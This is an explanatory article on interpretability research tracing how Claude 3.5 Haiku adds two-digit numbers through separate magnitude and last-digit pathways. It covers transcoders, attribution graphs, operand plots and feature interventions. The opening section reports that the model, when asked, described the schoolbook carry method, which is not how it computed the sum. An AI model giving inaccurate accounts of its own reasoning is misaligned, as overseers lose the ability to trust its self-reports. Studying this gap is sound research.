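# How Claude adds two numbers: separate estimates of size and last digit, and the different method it describes

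## The sum 36+59 and the method used to trace it

Claude is a family of large language models from Anthropic. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a text. On March 27, 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two papers on the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in October 2024. Among other things, they traced how the model adds two small numbers, using 36+59 as the example. They found that one set of internal steps estimates the size of the sum, another determines its last digit, and later steps combine the two results to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described a different method, the one taught in schools, which is to add the ones and carry the 1.

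Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain the tracing technique in the methods paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and try it on a few cases, including addition. They picked small sums because most language models and most adults can do them. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, covers a wider range of behavior, from rhyming to medical diagnosis, and includes the exchange in which the model explains its answer.

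Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, mentions two simpler ways the model might have added. It could have memorized an addition table from its training text, or it could follow the longhand method taught in school. Both are plausible. A table covering all ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 would have only 10,000 entries, which is small for a model of this kind.

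For comparison, a pupil adding 36 and 59 longhand starts with the ones column, where 6+9=15. The pupil writes down the 5 and carries the 1 into the tens column to get 3+5+1=9, so the result is 95. The ones column comes first because the tens digit depends on its carry. A pupil who forgets the carry gets 85. Any other method also has to avoid that error, with or without an explicit carry.

### From the prompt to the answer

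The researchers gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=". A fixed procedure first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers or punctuation marks. The model then produces its output one token at a time. In the models studied, each whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token, so the model produces both digits of the answer, 95, at once.

A model that writes out its working can use each token it has produced as input for the next. With the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the next token is already the answer, so both digits must be ready at the end of a single run through the network. The model could still, in principle, carry within that run. The run passes through many layers in sequence, so early layers could find the last digit and the carry, and later layers could use the carry to find the tens digit. Finding out whether this happens requires looking at what the layers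 compute.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the usual design for language models. At the position of every token in the prompt, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts out as a representation of the token itself, and each layer changes it by addition:

*stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output*

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, stresses how much depends on this simple form. Every component only adds to the stream, so the stream's content at any depth is the starting list plus all the contributions so far, and researchers can ask where each contribution came from.

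Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads, and for every position, each head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one. These weights are called the attention pattern. The head then brings in a transformed mixture of what those positions hold, in proportion to the weights. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works at each position separately. It consists of many artificial neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero.

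The model predicts the answer to the addition prompt at the last position, the "=" token. Attention carries information about 36 and 59 from their positions to "=", where the MLP layers can combine it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at "=" into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. The model has added correctly if the token 95 has the highest probability.

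Ameisen and colleagues ran the prompt "calc: a+b=" for all 10,000 combinations of a and b from 0 to 99. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the correct sum its highest score every time. They also tested 18L, a smaller research model with 18 layers, trained only on general text without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Its accuracy was 98.6%. They included the prefix "calc:" because 18L does much better with it, though Haiku does not need it. They found similar families of internal units for addition in both models, but those in 18L were less precise, which they suggest may explain its errors.

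### Features and the transcoder

The steps of the computation are hard to trace through individual neurons, because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also point out in *circuit-tracer* that neurons are often somewhat active whatever the input, which makes it unclear when one is really responding.

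Later work has weakened this objection to neurons. Arora and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behavior on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged that tracing computations through raw neurons could be informative, but in their comparisons neurons did clearly worse than the units they chose, which they call features.

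A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and that people can often interpret, such as "this number ends in 6". Researchers obtain features by training a second network alongside the model. The relevant type is the transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explored in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Training penalizes both the difference between the transcoder's output and the layer's output and the amount of activity among the features.

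An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, also yields features, but it only decomposes and reconstructs the activity at one point in the network. A transcoder replaces the computation of an MLP layer and describes how the layer's output arises from its input. Following a sum from the operands (the two numbers being added) to the answer requires this kind of description.

Ameisen and colleagues used a variant, the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. For example, the reconstructed output of the tenth MLP layer is the sum of contributions from features in layers one to ten. This makes the traced paths much shorter. With a separate transcoder for each layer, information that the model keeps over many layers appears as a chain of near-identical features. On the prompt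 "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the researchers found a seven-step chain in which every feature stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features of the first layer.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. In the largest transcoder they trained for this model, an average of 235 features were active per token.

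Replacing the original model's MLP layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model. It imitates the original imperfectly, and small errors in early layers grow in later ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, with corrections that apply only to that prompt. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. They also hold fixed the attention patterns from the original model's run on the prompt, along with the scaling factors that keep the numbers in the stream within bounds. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same activity and output as the original. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer by the same steps.

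Freezing the attention patterns makes it possible to divide the input to any feature exactly among its sources. A head computes its pattern from the content of the stream by a nonlinear formula, so while the pattern can change, the effect of one feature on another depends on everything else in the stream. Once the pattern is fixed, the head just multiplies and adds, and the features' own activation thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left.

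Because the method freezes attention patterns, it can show that information about 36 arrived at the "=" position, but not why the attention heads moved it there. For some prompts this leaves out everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The trace shows only that the model answered "B" because of a feature that responds to the option's label, not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The team chose its main case studies, including addition, from prompts where it judged this to be less of a problem. Since then, the research group OpenMOSS has extended the technique with interpretable units for attention, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers graphs of this newer type for a small open model.

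### The attribution graph

The researchers use the local replacement model to build an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the candidate output tokens and the error terms. Each error node represents a part of the model's activity that the transcoder failed to reproduce. It has arrows leading out but none leading in, so a trace cannot go back past it.

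Each arrow, or edge, from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has a strength:

*A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)*

Here *a(s)* is the source's activity on this prompt, and *w(s→t)* is a weight that is fixed for the prompt. The weight measures how closely the numbers the source adds to the residual stream match the pattern the target responds to. It includes every direct route from source to target, both within one position and between positions through the frozen attention heads. It excludes routes through a third feature because the graph shows those as separate edges.

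Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target feature at the "=" position becomes active only if its total input exceeds 1.5. A feature for "one operand ends in 6" has activity 2.0 and a weight of 0.5 to the target, so its edge has strength 1.0. A feature for "the other operand ends in 9" has activity 3.0 and weight 0.4, which gives 1.2. A third feature, with activity 4.0 and weight −0.1, contributes −0.4, and an error node adds 0.1. The total is 1.9, so the target is active. Without the first feature, the total would be 0.9 and the target would be inactive. The graph therefore breaks each feature's input down into amounts that add up to the total, which a list of features active together would not do.

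Even for a short prompt, such a graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They first estimate each node's direct and indirect influence on the output. They ignore the signs of the edge weights and rescale them so that the weights into any one node sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, and a node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. They then keep enough of the most influential nodes to cover about 80% of the total influence, and enough of the edges between these nodes to cover about 98% of the influence that remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

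Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the cutoffs for convenience. On one prompt that called for an acronym, the 80% cutoff left 55 nodes and a 95% cutoff left 236. Many pruned graphs still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The features in the resulting network have no names, so people have to label them. They usually do this by looking at the passages of text on which a feature is most active and guessing what the passages have in common. Arithmetic allows a better check, because researchers can measure a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums and display it on a 100-by-100 grid, called an operand plot. This check mattered because the team had made numerous mistakes when working from text passages alone, such as labeling a feature that detects a 6 and a 9 in the operands as one that detects a sum ending in 5. Such errors are presumably more common and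 harder to notice in areas of language where no such complete check exists.

In the last simplification step, the researchers combined features with similar roles into a supernode, which appears as a single box in the published diagrams. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D was relevant to the acronym, and all three features fed into the same later features, so the researchers treated them as one. They grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried covered all the cases they needed. The boxes in the diagram for 36+59 therefore depend partly on human judgment about which differences between features can be ignored.

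Analyzing a prompt this way takes a few hours of human effort, by Anthropic's estimate, even when the prompt is only tens of words long. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from these successes. Addition is one of them, so the clarity of this example doesn't show how easy the rest of the model is to understand.

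In a joint review from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, with researchers from Google DeepMind and other groups, compare an attribution graph to the record of one run of a program. The graph can show how a model computes 57+39, but it does not directly give the general procedure for *x*+*y*. Finding that procedure requires studying many sums together, as the operand plots do for individual features.

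Outsiders can use the technique, though not on Claude, whose weights are not public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free version on May 29, 2025, for models that anyone can download. Hanna and colleagues describe the software, which handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models plan their words ahead, applied it to the Qwen-3 family with simpler per-layer transcoders. Computing a graph took between a few seconds and two minutes. Most of the effort goes into training the transcoder beforehand and interpreting the graph afterward.

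The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers run the original model on the same prompt, suppress a chosen group of features by pushing its activity below normal, often to the negative of its original value, and record what changes. If the graph is right, features further along the same path should weaken, those on other paths should stay about the same, and the answer should change in a way that fits the suppressed group's role. The experiment's design guarantees that some of these effects will agree with the graph, in particular direct effects in the layers where the researchers hold the altered activity in place. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output, which for 36+59 means the number it produces in place of 95.

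## The two pathways in 36+59, step by step

Each box in the published diagram for 36+59 has a short label, such as "sum ~92". These labels come mainly from operand plots, so readers need to know how to read such a plot to follow the trace.

### Reading an operand plot

Each row of the 100-by-100 grid is a value of the first operand, *a*, from 0 to 99, and each column is a value of the second operand, *b*. A cell's shading shows how active one feature was at the "=" token of the prompt "calc: a+b=" with those two numbers. The cell for 36+59 is in row 36 and column 59. Ameisen and colleagues adapted this kind of display from Nikankin and colleagues, who had used it for individual neurons.

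A feature that depends on only one operand produces stripes. If it is active whenever *a* is 36, whatever *b* is, it fills row 36 and appears as a horizontal line. A feature that depends only on *b* produces vertical stripes. If it is active when *b* is in the fifties, it fills ten neighboring columns, which form a solid band. If it is active when *b* ends in 9, it fills columns 9, 19, 29 and so on up to 99, which appear as ten thin, evenly spaced lines.

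Cells with the same sum lie on a diagonal. The 96 pairs that make 95, from 0+95 to 95+0, form one diagonal between two edges of the grid. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" has twenty parallel diagonals, one for each of the sums 5, 15, 25, up to 195.

If a feature responds only to a particular combination of operands, its plot consists of separate points. A feature that responded only to 36+59 would have a single dark cell. A feature that responded whenever one operand ended in 6 and the other in 9 would have a regular grid of points, because the same combination of last digits repeats every ten rows and every ten columns. The plot would have 100 of these points with the 6 in the first operand and 100 with the 6 in the second.

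These shapes can also be blurred, which Lindsey and colleagues read as a less precise version of the same condition. A blurred patch around row 36 and column 60 means "*a* is near 36 and *b* is near 60". A wide, blurred diagonal band means the sum is roughly a certain size.

The plots distinguish features that can look alike on a single sum. On 36+59, a feature for "6 and 9" and a feature for "the sum ends in 5" are both active. On 31+54 (85), only the second should be active. The points in the "6 and 9" plot all lie on the diagonals of the "sum ends in 5" plot, but they cover 200 of the 1,000 cells on those diagonals.

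An operand plot shows when a feature is active, but not what effect it has or how it behaves in other kinds of text. To show a feature's effects, the researchers drew an output weight plot, which shows how strongly the feature directly raises or lowers each number's score as an answer. Their example feature raises the scores of numbers ending in 5. For features at the operands' positions, they drew an embedding weight plot, which shows how strongly each number token activates the feature. Their example feature for this plot responds to numbers in the fifties.

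### Sorting the features by role and precision

Ameisen and colleagues sorted the addition features along two axes. One is the feature's role in the computation, which depends on what the condition that activates it applies to. Add features respond to a property of one operand, so their plots have horizontal or vertical stripes. Some join two conditions with "or". For example, a feature active when either operand ends in 9 would have stripes in both directions. Add features are named for their effect, as with "add 9", which causes the model to output a number nine greater than another number in the text.

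Lookup-table features are active when each operand meets its own condition, and their plots show points or patches. Sum features respond to a property of the result, and their plots show diagonals. The researchers also found features that are active on most of the 10,000 sums, so these can't help tell one sum from another. A miscellaneous group of features had odd or mixed patterns and less influence on the answer.

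The other axis is the kind of condition, especially how precise it is. Some features respond to an exact last digit and some to an exact number. Others respond to a range with sharp edges, for example 2 or 10 numbers wide, or to a fuzzy range from 2 to 50 wide. The widest fuzzy ranges cover half of the possible operands and indicate little more than whether a number is large or small.

A condition can also be modular, meaning it depends only on the remainder after division by some number. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, and the remainder after division by 100 is the last two digits. These were the common cases, but the researchers also found a few features that depend on remainders after division by 2, 5, 25 or 50. A modular condition can be precise without giving any information about size. For example, "the sum ends in 5" is true of both 5 and 195. The condition "the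 sum is near 92" rules out both numbers but doesn't determine the last digit.

A few features respond to how a number is written, for example whether it starts with 51. Ameisen and colleagues say these have little influence on addition, but elsewhere in the paper they count features for numbers starting with 9 or 95 among the important ones in their graphs. The role of these features is therefore less settled than that of the others.

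In the labels, "_" stands for any digits and "~" for "approximately", so "_5" is any number ending in 5 and "~57" is a number near 57. The diagram for 36+59 contains these boxes at the "=" token:

| Role | Last digit | Last two digits | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | add _9 | – | add ~57 |
| Lookup-table | _6 + _9 | – | ~36 + ~60; ~40 + ~50 |
| Sum | sum = _5 | sum = _95 | sum ~92 |

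### From the operands to the "=" token

The trace begins at the tokens 36 and 59, where early features pick out each number's last digit, the number itself and its approximate size. For 36, these include a feature for numbers ending in 6 and one for numbers near 30. For 59, they include one for numbers ending in 9 and one for numbers near 59. One of the features for a final 6 is also active on the words "six" and "June", so not all of these features are specific to arithmetic.

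The last digit and the size of 36 both come from a single token, but from this point on different features represent them, and these can feed into different later steps. Attention heads then move this information to the "=" token, where most of the computation happens.

Both add features in the diagram concern 59. One represents its last digit and the other its approximate size. The diagram has no corresponding boxes for 36, which enters at the lookup step because lookup-table features receive input both from the add features and, through attention, from the operands themselves. In the trace, 59 is therefore the amount to add and 36 is the number to add it to, even though the order doesn't affect the sum.

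### The approximate-magnitude pathway

The size of 59 activates "add ~57", a feature for adding something near 57. That feature feeds the lookup-table feature "~36 + ~60", which also requires a first operand near 36. The lookup-table feature then feeds "sum ~92", which represents the rough size of the result.

Each label is the researchers' name for a blurred region in a plot and indicates roughly where that region lies. The feature "add ~57" is active on 59 because 59 falls within its range, just as the early feature labeled "~30" is active on 36. The model does not hold any of the numbers in the labels, so they make no sense as arithmetic. The operand 59 becomes 57, then 60. Adding 36 and 60 gives 96, but the next label is 92, and the correct sum is 95.

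The model has only the feature's activity, which is a single quantity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "sum ~92" feature has an activity of 5.0 when the sum is exactly 92 and 4.2 when the sum is 3 higher or lower. Then 36+59=95 and 30+59=89 would both give 4.2. A later step that depended on this feature alone could not distinguish the two sums, and no step could recover the number 92 from the activity, because 92 appears only in the feature's label.

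A box can also contain several features under one label, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that the features in the approximate lookup and sum boxes vary in precision. "Sum ~92" is therefore better understood as several overlapping estimates, some more precise than others, than as one estimate with a fixed margin of error.

### The last-digit pathway

The last-digit pathway has the same sequence of roles, but its conditions are exact. The feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds "add _9", which feeds the lookup-table feature "_6 + _9", which feeds "sum = _5". (The text of the biology paper calls the number ending in 9 the left operand, but in 36+59 it is the right one.)

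The digit 5 first appears at the lookup step. Before it, the features on this pathway represent only the digits 6 and 9. The input features cannot produce a general feature for sums ending in 5 in a single step, so the model needs an intermediate feature that responds to this particular pair of digits. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model, like many people, has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers.

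This part of the method therefore resembles the first step of the schoolbook method. The rest differs because a pupil needs the carry before finding the tens digit, while the model's features for the size of the sum become active without the last digit being computed first.

### Where the pathways meet

The estimate and the last digit combine in "sum = _95", a feature for sums ending in 95, which feeds the output token 95. Only one number close to 92 ends in 5, so the two pathways together can identify the answer, though neither does alone. When the researchers suppressed the last-digit features of one operand, the magnitude pathway stayed mostly intact, which supports treating the two pathways as separate.

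Even "sum = _95" does not fully specify the answer, because two operands up to 99 can also add to 195 (96+99, 97+98 and the same pairs reversed). The feature is modular, and its effect on the output extends to larger numbers ending in 95. For this reason the researchers examined output weights for all numbers up to 999, although they published most of the plots only up to 99. The model still needs information about size to choose 95 over 195, and features for approximate size do act on the output directly.

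Many features along both pathways directly affect the output as well as feeding the next box. Approximate features raise the scores of all numbers in their range, and "_6 + _9" raises the scores of numbers ending in 5. The final scores combine these contributions with those of "sum = _95". Ameisen and colleagues found that almost no feature represents the complete answer until the very last layers.

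The researchers also deliberately simplified the diagram by omitting parts of the graph that they considered necessary but uninteresting, such as features indicating that the text is a math problem. They chose not to measure how much of the model's behavior the remaining boxes account for, so the diagram shows a route by which information about 36 and 59 reaches the answer, but not how much of the answer depends on that route.

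### Two pathways or three

In the methods paper, Ameisen and colleagues describe three paths for this example: a low-precision path, a moderate-precision path and a last-digit path. In the companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues reproduce the same diagram but describe a single "low-precision pathway" next to the exact one. The usual account also has two pathways, one for the approximate size and one for the last digit.

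The difference lies in the two approximate lookup boxes. The chain from "add ~57" through "~36 + ~60" appears to be the moderate-precision path. Judging by its label, the box "~40 + ~50" belongs to the low-precision path, which starts from broad features for each operand's size, such as "~30" for 36. If so, the model makes a coarse and a somewhat finer estimate of the sum at the same time, and both contribute to "sum ~92".

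Merging the two is reasonable for most purposes. Both carry the same kind of information, and no sharp boundary separates them, since the widths of the fuzzy ranges vary from 2 to 50. But merging them hides that the fuller diagram has several estimates of different quality, which combine to give the useful precision at the end. A reader of the two-pathway account might instead imagine a single estimate, good to within a few units, which the last digit then corrects.

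The term "approximate-magnitude pathway" covers both the low-precision and the moderate-precision path.

### The same connections in other sums

The researchers also examined what they call virtual weights to find out whether the model adds other numbers in the same way. In an attribution graph, the weight from one feature to another depends partly on the prompt, because some routes pass through attention. The virtual weight is the part that is the same for every prompt, and it covers only direct connections within one position.

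Virtual weights can mislead because millions of features share the same residual stream. Two features that are never active together may still have a large weight between them, which then has no effect on what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. For addition, they reduced the problem by considering only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense given the operand plots of the two features they linked.

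Ameisen and colleagues found that the boxes from 36+59 are part of a larger network. "Add _9" feeds "_6 + _9" and the lookup-table features for other digits, such as "_0 + _9" and "_9 + _9". "_6 + _9" feeds a series of sum features, including those for results ending in 15, 25, 35, 55 and 65. Which of these becomes active probably depends on the magnitude features. For example, 36+19 has the same last digits as 36+59, but its smaller estimate would favor the feature for sums ending in 55.

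The "sum = _5" feature likewise receives input from several lookup-table features, including "_4 + _1" and "_8 + _7". It responds to the final 5 in both cases, but only the second pair produces a carry, so the feature's activity alone does not indicate whether to add 1 to the tens digit.

The approximate features have similar connections. "~36 + ~60" receives input from both "add ~57" and "add ~62", although only "add ~57" appears in the trace for 36+59. This is further evidence that the numbers in the labels mark overlapping ranges. An operand of 59 and one a few units larger can reach the same lookup-table feature through different add features.

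These connections make it unlikely that the arrangement is specific to one sum, but they are connections between the transcoder's features. 36+59 is the only plain sum of the form "calc: a+b=" for which the researchers describe suppression experiments in the original model.

### The smaller model

The researchers developed much of their method on 18L, the small research model, and took their acronym and factual recall examples from it. For addition, they showed results from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead because its patterns were clearer, although the patterns have the same structure in both models. With the paper, Ameisen and colleagues published an interactive map of 2,931 addition features in 18L.

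The features in 18L, the smaller model, are less precise, which could matter most where the two pathways meet. If the estimate of the sum is too imprecise to separate 85 from 95, knowing that the sum ends in 5 is not enough to determine the answer. The model gets about 140 of the 10,000 sums wrong. To test directly whether imprecise features cause these errors, one could check whether they occur where the features are least precise and whether the wrong answers tend to be off by ten.

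A poor transcoder could also make features look blurred when the model's computation is sharp. The overall measurements give no particular reason to suspect this. The largest transcoder for 18L had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% with an average of 88 active features per token, compared with 21.7% and 235 for Haiku's, though error rates for two such different models are not strictly comparable.

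18L has similar features even though it was never trained to be an assistant, so features of this kind can develop from learning to predict text alone. The difference between the models is harder to interpret.

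## Lookup-table features, why they are needed and where else they act

Ameisen and colleagues write the rule for a lookup-table feature as "condition1(a) AND condition2(b)", so each operand has to meet its own condition.

The model can look up the last digit of a sum without having memorized the whole sum. A table of whole sums for numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000 entries, or 5,050 if 36+59 and 59+36 share one. A table of last digits needs only 100, or 55 if order doesn't matter, because each entry covers many sums. For example, the entry for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 covers 100 sums, including 6+9, 16+39 and 96+99.

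A feature for one whole sum would also fit the definition, with "*a* is 36" and "*b* is 59" as its two conditions, so the term "lookup table" describes only the form of a feature. Whether a model has memorized sums or only pairs of digits depends on how broad the conditions are, and in the diagram for 36+59 they are broad.

### Why one step is not enough

It would seem simpler for the model to go straight from the operands to "the sum ends in 5". It can't, because a feature is active only if the total of its weighted inputs exceeds a threshold. If all these inputs come directly from the two operands, the total has the form

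*total(a, b) = f(a) + g(b)*

Here *f(a)* is the first operand's contribution and *g(b)* is the second's. Training can give *f* and *g* any value for any number, but the contribution of *a* cannot depend on *b*.

Now take two sums, *x*+*y* and *z*+*w*, and exchange their second operands to get *x*+*w* and *z*+*y*. The same four contributions appear in both pairs of sums:

*total(x, y) + total(z, w) = f(x) + g(y) + f(z) + g(w) = total(x, w) + total(z, y)*

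Suppose the feature has threshold *T* and is active on both *x*+*y* and *z*+*w*. The left side is then greater than 2*T*, and so is the right side. The two totals on the right therefore cannot both be *T* or less, so the feature must also be active on *x*+*w* or *z*+*y*. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

A feature for sums ending in 5 has to be active on 6+9 and 7+8, which both make 15. By the constraint, it must also be active on 6+8, which is 14, or on 7+9, which is 16. Changing the weights doesn't avoid this. For example, if the threshold is 2 and the totals for 6+9 and 7+8 are both 3, the totals for 6+8 and 7+9 must add up to 6. Lowering the total for 6+8 to 1 makes the feature inactive there but raises the total for 7+9 to 5.

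On an operand plot, the four sums are the corners of a rectangle. If a one-step feature is active at two opposite corners, it must be active at at least one of the other two. Stripes and single patches satisfy this rule, but a thin diagonal line does not, because a rectangle with two opposite corners on the line has its other two corners off it.

The approximate-magnitude pathway has the same limit. A one-step feature can detect that the sum is at least 90, since each operand can contribute its own size, but it can't detect that the sum is near 95. A one-step feature active on both 36+59 and 59+36 would also have to be active on either 36+36, which is 72, or 59+59, which is 118. This explains why the diagram has lookup-table boxes on both pathways.

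### Two steps with pair detectors

A single unit can detect one pair of last digits. Let its first input be 1 if the first operand ends in 6 and 0 otherwise, and its second input be 1 if the second operand ends in 9 and 0 otherwise. Both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5. On 36+59 the weighted inputs sum to 2, so the unit is active. They sum to 1 on 36+58 and 37+59, and to 0 on 37+58, so the unit is inactive on all three.

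A layer of 100 such units, one for each ordered pair of digits, always has exactly one active unit. Suppose an active unit outputs 1 and an inactive one outputs 0. A unit in the next layer can then detect sums ending in 5. It has a weight of 1 from each of the ten detectors whose digits add up to 5 or 15, a weight of 0 from the other 90, and a threshold of 0.5. It handles the four sums from the previous example correctly:

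| Sum | Active pair detector | Input to "sum ends in 5" | "Sum ends in 5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6+9 = 15 | (6, 9) | 1 | active |
| 7+8 = 15 | (7, 8) | 1 | active |
| 6+8 = 14 | (6, 8) | 0 | inactive |
| 7+9 = 16 | (7, 9) | 0 | inactive |

The second unit also just adds weighted inputs and applies a threshold. The constraint doesn't apply to it because its inputs can no longer be separated into a part that depends only on *a* and a part that depends only on *b*.

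Claude's "_6 + _9" feature is slightly more complicated than the detector in this example because it responds to the two digits in either order. The constraint also rules out computing this in one step, since a feature active on both 6+9 and 9+6 would also have to be active on 6+6 or 9+9. The feature must therefore receive some input that the model has already processed. The trace for 36+59 is consistent with this, because "add _9" comes between the operand and the lookup-table feature, but a graph of one sum can't show how the model handles both orders.

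The constraint makes an intermediate step necessary, but that step doesn't have to consist of pair detectors. If the network represented the two last digits as quantities, it could instead use 18 units, the first active when the digits add up to at least 1, the second when they add up to at least 2, and so on up to 18. To detect a final 5, the next layer would add the outputs of "at least 5" and "at least 15" and subtract those of "at least 6" and "at least 16". For 6+9 this gives 1−1+1−0=1, and for both 6+8 and 7+9 it gives 0. The same 18 units would be enough for all ten last digits.

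So the claim that Claude's intermediate features respond to pairs rests on empirical evidence, not mathematical necessity. That evidence comes through a transcoder, whose training rewards having few active features and so might favor pair detectors even if the model used something else. In another model, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a group of addition features that had no noticeable effect when suppressed at realistic strengths, which suggests they were artifacts of incomplete training.

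### Connections across all two-digit sums

If the model adds in two steps, each sum feature should receive input from many lookup-table features, not only from the one that is active on 36+59. The fixed weights between features, or virtual weights, make it possible to check this without tracing every sum separately. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the weight from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* as

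*V(s→t) = (sum of the vectors that s writes before t's layer) · (the vector that t responds to)*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. As an invented example, suppose the residual stream had only three entries. The source writes (2, 1, 0) at one layer and (1, 0, 1) at the next, which add up to (3, 1, 1). If the target responds to the pattern (1, −1, 0), the weight is 3−1+0=2.

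No prompt appears in this formula, hence the interference between features that are never active together. One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together in ordinary text:

*adjusted weight = V(s→t) × average of (a(s) × a(t)) / average of a(t)*

Ameisen and colleagues tried this adjustment on a feature of 18L that predicts the names of games, and many more of its strongest connections then made sense. But the adjustment can also rank a connection with a tiny weight highly just because the two features are often active together. For addition, they relied instead on the cutoff that requires each feature to be active on at least 10 sums.

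The connections that remained largely follow the two-step pattern. The feature "sum = _5" has many lookup-table inputs, like the unit with ten inputs in the example above. The published map also contains a feature labeled "~58 + ~37", which is roughly "~36 + ~60" with the operands swapped. Judging by these labels, the model has separate approximate features for the two orders of the operands.

Because of the cutoff of 10 sums, the map can't rule out that the model has also memorized some whole sums. A feature for 36+59 alone would be active on one sum, or on two if it ignored order, so the researchers would have dropped it.

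The map for 18L has 2,931 features, far more than the 100 pairs of last digits. This count does not measure the size of the model's digit table, because the features belong to a transcoder with 17 layers and include add features, sum features and many approximate ones.

### The same feature in citations and tables

The evidence so far comes from prompts of the form "calc: a+b=". Lindsey and colleagues also searched public text datasets for passages that activate the "_6 + _9" feature, and found it active in many that contain no written sum. They report that in these passages, adding 6 and 9 often gave a reason to expect the next token to end in 5, and they describe three examples.

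The first is a scanned table of astronomical measurements, full of misread characters. Each row gives the start and end time of a measurement period. The earlier periods lasted between 38 and 39 minutes, and the latest one began just after minute 6. The feature was most active where the model had to predict the minute when this latest period ended, 45. To get 45 by addition, the model has to work out the duration from the earlier rows and add it to the start time.

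The second example is a business table with a column of costs. The last two costs are $26,880 and $35,820, and the feature was active just before the second. Lindsey and colleagues say the column rises by $8,970 at each step, although these two differ by $8,940. With either figure, the model could predict the thousands by adding about 9 to 26 to get 35. If it does, the 9 is a rounded number that appears nowhere in the column.

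The third example is a citation that ends "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995", where 36 is the volume number of the journal *Polymer*. If a journal publishes one volume a year, a volume's year is its number plus the year before the journal was founded. *Polymer* was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959+36=1995. The two numbers being added again end in 9 and 6. Such citations are fairly common in the datasets the researchers used.

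Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph for this citation. The prompt stopped after the first digit of the year, so the model had to supply the token 995. Five boxes in the graph are of the same kinds as in plain addition: "add _6", "add ~36", "_6 + _9", "~36 + ~60" and a box for sums ending in 95. The others include two groups of journal-specific features, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in years ending in 0. The add features represent 36 in this graph, but 59 in 36+59.

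Neither 1959 nor 1960 appears in the citation. The model has to recall roughly when the journal began and adjust by one year, because the journal features indicate a year ending in 0 and the lookup-table feature needs a 9. The graph shows which features take part, but not how the model recognizes that it should add or which two numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave this to future work for all three examples.

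### Changing 1995 to 1998

A feature can be active in a passage without affecting what the model predicts there. To test its effect, the researchers intervened in the original model on the *Polymer* citation. They first suppressed "_6 + _9", and then suppressed it less strongly while activating "_9 + _9" in its place. Lindsey and colleagues give these probabilities for the most likely next tokens:

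| Intervention | Most likely completions |
|---|---|
| None | 995 (98.6%), 994 (0.4%) |
| "_6 + _9" at −2 times its normal activity | 997 (54.8%), 993 (22.2%), 998 (8.5%) |
| "_6 + _9" at −1 times its normal activity, "_9 + _9" activated | 998 (66.6%), 995 (18.2%), 997 (7.2%) |

Suppression alone made the model lose the correct last digit but keep the right decade. The features for the approximate size of the sum and for a recent year stayed at their normal activity, while those for a sum ending in 95 fell to zero. Suppression changed the answer mostly through these later features, since the lookup-table feature has only a weak direct effect on the output in this prompt.

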